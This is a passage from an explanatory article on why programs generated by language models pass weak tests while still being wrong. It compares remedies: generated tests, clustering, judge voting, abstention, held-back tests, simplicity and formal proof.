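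| Chosen to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three criteria | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

About four extra tests per task, chosen because they had caught other models' mistakes, caught most of the wrong programs that the other 750 caught. That is far fewer tests than the earlier formula requires when tests are random. This result also means that different models tend to fail on the same inputs, which is a problem for the methods below that rely on wrong programs disagreeing.

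With 100 attempts per task, ChatGPT wrote at least one program that passed the original tests on 94.0% of tasks, and at least one that passed the extended tests on 91.1%. The attempts therefore usually included a correct program that better tests could have selected, but the original tests could not always rule out the wrong ones.

### New tests that reject correct programs

An extra test can only reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, but it may also reject correct ones. Chambon and colleagues measured both effects in July 2026 on problems from CodeContests. A language model read each problem and one correct human solution, then wrote a small program to generate test inputs. It made ten attempts per problem, each producing 15 inputs. The expected outputs came from human solutions, and the researchers discarded an attempt unless at least two solutions gave the same outputs for all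 15 inputs.

Of 300 randomly chosen problems, 257 received new tests. The researchers checked these tests against human submissions that the dataset lists as wrong, and against others that they trusted as correct because those had passed all the original tests.

| Over 257 problems | Original tests | With generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that pass, average | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Wrong programs that pass, median problem | 0.60% | 0.00% |
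| Problems where more than 5% of wrong programs pass | 81 | 27 |
| Trusted programs that pass, average | 99.99% | 89.98% |

The ratio t/f, which limits how much repeated sampling can help, rises from about 12 to 43. If a generator wrote a correct program 10% of the time, the wrong share would fall from 43% to 17% based on these averages. This estimate is rough because it treats the averages as if they described a single problem.

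It also counts every rejected trusted program as correct, though some were wrong. The stricter tests rejected trusted programs on 134 of the 257 problems, and on 20 of these they rejected more than half. Chambon and colleagues looked at individual cases in a smaller sample. On one problem, 7% of the trusted programs failed because they had real bugs that the original tests had missed. On another, the new inputs were so demanding that 88% failed, mostly by running out of time. On a third, about half failed on an input that was invalid under the problem's rules.

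These figures are for the tests before filtering. The researchers then deleted new tests that too many trusted programs failed, and dropped a problem if its tests still rejected more than a quarter of the trusted programs or accepted more than 5% of the wrong ones. Dropping problems also lowers the wrong share, but by changing the mix of tasks. The researchers note that filtering too strictly could leave mostly easy problems.

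Test generation also failed on some of the problems that needed it most. In the smaller sample, 10 of 50 problems received no new tests. On four of those ten, 12% to 61% of the wrong programs passed the original tests.

### What recent error rates describe

Some recent estimates of the wrong share are much lower than those for HumanEval. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took working programs, inserted up to four one-line bugs in each, and asked nine models, including GPT-5.1-Codex, to repair them with as few changes as possible. To check the repairs that passed the tests, it submitted 216 of them to the online judge of LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own hidden tests, and the judge rejected four (about 2%).

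| Passing programs checked | Stronger check | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's HumanEval programs, one per task | HumanEval+ | 20 of 145 (14%) |
| Repairs to SWE-bench Verified issues by three systems | The projects' full test suites | 7.8% |
| Repairs of inserted bugs that differ from the reference solution | LeetCode's judge | 4 of 216 (1.9%) |
| Random sample of repairs of inserted bugs | Experts reading the code | 0 of 100 |

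A model repairing one bad line starts with a nearly correct program, so the tests only have to catch errors in what the model changes. The difference between 14% and 1.9% therefore doesn't mean that weak tests have stopped being a problem. The benchmark paper also explains the difference this way, and cites a "false-positive rate" of 6.5% for programs written from scratch on LiveCodeBench, though that term could mean either the wrong share or the false acceptance rate.

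The samples are also small. Four rejections in 216 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 4.7%. If 3% of the repairs were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time. Neither figure from this benchmark involves choosing among many candidates, so they describe ordinary passing repairs and are weak evidence about heavy selection.

### Agreement between candidates

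When the available tests can't distinguish between the candidates, a system can compare the candidates with each other. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how AlphaCode did this in programming contests. Filtering with each problem's example tests removed about 99% of the candidates but could still leave tens of thousands. A second model, trained to write test inputs from problem descriptions, generated new ones. AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on these inputs and grouped programs that gave the same outputs into clusters. It then took one program from each cluster, starting with the largest.

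This doesn't require knowing the right outputs, and even invalid inputs can help separate programs that behave differently. Taking the largest clusters first gave the best results. The paper suggests this may be because correct programs tend to behave alike, while a program can be wrong in many ways.

Under random choice among passing programs, success depends on R, the total probability of correct programs that pass, and W, the total probability of wrong programs that pass. Under clustering, it depends on whether R is larger than the probability of the most common *single* wrong behaviour. The table gives the chance of choosing a correct program when 30% of the passing programs are correct and the new inputs separate every behaviour.

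| How the wrong 70% behave | Random choice | Largest of the clusters among 100 passing programs | Largest cluster, unlimited programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 different ways, 5% each | 30% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| One way 40%, six others 5% each | 30% | about 11% | 0% |

Clustering needs no new expected outputs, and it nearly removes the problem when the wrong programs disagree with each other. If many of them share a mistake, though, clustering does worse than choosing at random, and drawing more candidates makes it worse still.

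*CodeT* (2022) applies the idea to tests as well as programs. A language model writes the programs and the tests, including the tests' expected outputs, so either can be wrong. The system runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Groups with more programs that pass more tests rank higher, and the system submits any program from the top group. The method assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples, and that two wrong programs will rarely pass the same tests by chance.

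Using more tests takes more computation. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) ran CodeT for comparison with up to 500 generated tests per task on HumanEval+ but only up to 100 on LiveCodeBench, where the problems and solutions are longer.

Selection can fail when many wrong programs share the same mistake, as in this invented case for HumanEval/30. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 40 tests, and a group's score is its number of programs times the number of tests they pass. Thirty programs are correct, 40 contain the needless `int`, and the rest are wrong in other ways. Thirty-six of the tests have the right expected output, and four of these use decimals. Neither the correct group nor the `int` group passes the four faulty tests. The correct group passes the other 36 and scores 30 × 36 = 1,080. The `int` group also fails the four valid decimal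 tests but scores 40 × 32 = 1,280, so the system submits an `int` program. If those 40 programs had instead contained 20 different mistakes, each shared by two programs, none of these groups could have scored more than 2 × 40 = 80.

*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to filter generated tests when no reference solution exists. A model writes programs and tests separately, and the method runs them against each other and discards the tests that this comparison marks as invalid. If the model makes the same mistake in both its programs and tests, though, the method could keep a faulty test and discard a good one.

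### Asking more than one judge

Rerunning the same tests on a program adds nothing, but a language model judging the same answer more than once may give different verdicts, and so may different models. Iyengar works out when taking a majority vote over these verdicts increases errors instead of reducing them.

Let T_k and F_k be the chances that a majority of k judgements accepts a correct answer and a wrong one. If a candidate is correct with chance p, the success rate on a task with unlimited candidates is

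pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k)

A vote among k judgements gives a lower ceiling than a single judgement exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

Voting does harm when it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. This can happen because a majority vote amplifies whichever verdict the judges give more often.

| | One judgement | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
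| Correct answers that each judge accepts 90% of the time | 90% | 97% |
| Wrong answers that each judge accepts 30% of the time | 30% | 22% |
| Wrong answers that each judge accepts 70% of the time | 70% | 78% |

Voting raises the acceptance of correct answers by a factor of 1.08. If the wrong answers are like those in the second row, their acceptance falls and voting helps. If they are like those in the third row, their acceptance rises by a factor of 1.12 and the ceiling drops.

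Iyengar tested this on verdicts from the eight language models mentioned earlier. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of them. Going from one judgement to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a proportionally smaller increase. Nine judgements lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely moved, from 71.8% to 71.7%, so the extra judgements were mostly wasted.

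On GPQA's science questions, voting reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased the acceptance of correct answers by 7%. Voting over nine judgements raised the ceiling for 86% of the questions and, with 64 candidates, added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate.

If judges made independent random errors, voting would have helped on both sets. On MATH-500, many errors came from particular answers that most judges got wrong, much as an overfit program passes the same test suite every time. The judges were not grading programs, and judges of code may consistently make different mistakes.

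### Giving up on hard tasks

Stopping as soon as one program passes saves computation but, as explained earlier, doesn't lower the wrong share. Giving up on a task when few or no programs have passed, by contrast, keeps hard tasks out of the accepted set without changing the tests or the generator, so it is the most direct test of the task-mix explanation.

In the earlier model of easy and hard tasks, about 90% of candidates pass on an easy task and 35% on a hard one. A system could draw ten candidates and submit one only if at least seven pass.

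| | Correct submission | Wrong submission | No submission | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 16% |
| Ten attempts, submit if any pass | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 28% |
| Ten attempts, submit if at least seven pass | 55.6% | 2.7% | 41.6% | 5% |

The last rule gives almost the same number of correct programs as a single attempt, but only a quarter as many wrong ones. It uses the extra candidates to identify which tasks are hard, whereas the rule in the middle row uses them to answer those tasks anyway. The wrong share on each task stays at 4% or 63% throughout. The last rule would fail on a task like HumanEval/30 if most candidates contained the `int` mistake, because nearly all of them would pass the tests.

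Real verifiers' scores carry some information about difficulty. Iyengar analysed repairs to SWE-bench Verified issues that a language model had scored for correctness. An issue's average score correlated at 0.59 with how often the agent solved it. A successful repair outscored an unsuccessful one 79% of the time across all issues, but only 75% of the time when both repairs were for the same issue. A small part of the verifier's apparent skill therefore came from recognising easier issues, which can't help with choosing among repairs to one issue but can help with deciding whether to submit any.

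Submitting only the repairs that the verifier scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and each issue got only one attempt. That measure treats a wrong repair and no repair as equally bad, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of withholding wrong repairs.

Optimising for success alone can raise the wrong share. In Iyengar's simulations on contest problems, systems that stopped at the first program that passed the tests and used the saved effort on unsolved problems had a success rate 0.56 points higher on average. But the unsolved problems tend to be harder, and the two-type model predicts a higher wrong share on hard problems. The effect may be small on these contest problems, because wrong programs rarely pass their public tests.

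Another option is to try a different model on the hard tasks, but the gain is limited because models tend to fail on the same ones. Mixing answers from Llama 3 8B and Gemma-7B on MATH raised coverage by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if the two models failed independently. On SWE-bench Verified, 175 submitted systems had all failed to resolve the same 26 of the 500 issues.

### Tests held back until after selection

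A system can hold back some tests during selection and run them only on the program it has chosen. This can correct an inflated score without improving the choice, as in Hu and Tang's experiments. To lower the wrong share, the system has to act on the results of the held-back tests. Suppose that in the two-type model, with unlimited attempts, these tests catch half of the overfit programs on every task and never reject a correct one.

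| | Correct submission | Wrong submission | No submission | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No held-back tests | 72% | 28% | 0% | 28% |
| Submit nothing if the chosen program fails | 72% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Draw again until a program passes both sets | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Drawing again finds more correct programs, but it also creates more chances for overfit programs to pass both the visible and the held-back tests. Because the held-back tests are now also used for selection, they no longer give an independent estimate of how good the submitted programs are. Used as a final check, HumanEval+ would have stopped 20 of the 145 GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests. Held-back tests that miss the same errors as the visible ones would have stopped fewer.

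### Preferring simpler programs

Another way to choose among passing programs is to pick the shortest one or, in program repair, the smallest change. The Occam bound described earlier gives some support for this, because a short program needs to pass fewer tests to provide the same evidence that it is correct.

Preferring short programs works well for HumanEval/30. The correct line has 39 characters and the one with `int` has 44. A table of the tested outputs grows by about 30 characters with each test like the one in the prompt, while the correct line stays the same length. Adding tests therefore makes the preference more effective against tables.

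A preference for simplicity favours short programs, so it helps only if the correct program is shorter than the wrong ones that pass. In program repair, it would have ranked GenProg's many wrong deletions near the top.

There is little direct evidence on the wrong share. In the Precise Debugging Benchmark, an average of 25% of the edits in the four rejected repairs were needed to fix the bugs, compared with 45% in the accepted ones. Larger rewrites may be riskier, but this evidence includes only four rejected repairs, and the experiment did not test choosing repairs by size. The benchmark also inserted its bugs one line at a time, which guaranteed that a small correct repair existed. For an ordinary software fault, the correct repair may be much larger than a wrong one that passes the tests.

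### Formal proof

A proof checker accepts a program only with a proof that the program meets a written specification, a precise statement of what its outputs must be, for every input the specification covers. No finite set of tests can guarantee this. Unless the checker has a fault, the false acceptance rate and the wrong share are both zero relative to that specification, however many candidates are sampled. Sampling more candidates can therefore add only programs that are correct by the same standard.

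A correct program still fails if the generator can't complete its proof, but when no wrong programs are accepted, such failures only mean that more attempts are needed. Brown and colleagues sampled proofs of 130 mathematics problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. With enough attempts, both Llama 3 models solved more of them than GPT-4o did with a single attempt. These were proofs of mathematical statements, whereas proving a program correct also requires someone to write down exactly what the program should do.

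The specification itself can still be wrong. A specification for HumanEval/30 might require every number in the output to be positive and to come from the input list. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. Requiring the output to also keep every positive number, in the original order and with any repeats, rules this program out. But if the specification also says that the input contains only whole numbers, as the examples in the prompt might suggest, a checker can prove the `int` program correct, because the specification, like the original tests, doesn't cover other numbers.

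HumanEval's reference solutions give some idea of how often people get an exact statement of a task wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* reports defects in 18 of the 164 solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. If one of the ten solutions with faulty logic served as the specification, a program proved to match it would be wrong on the same inputs.
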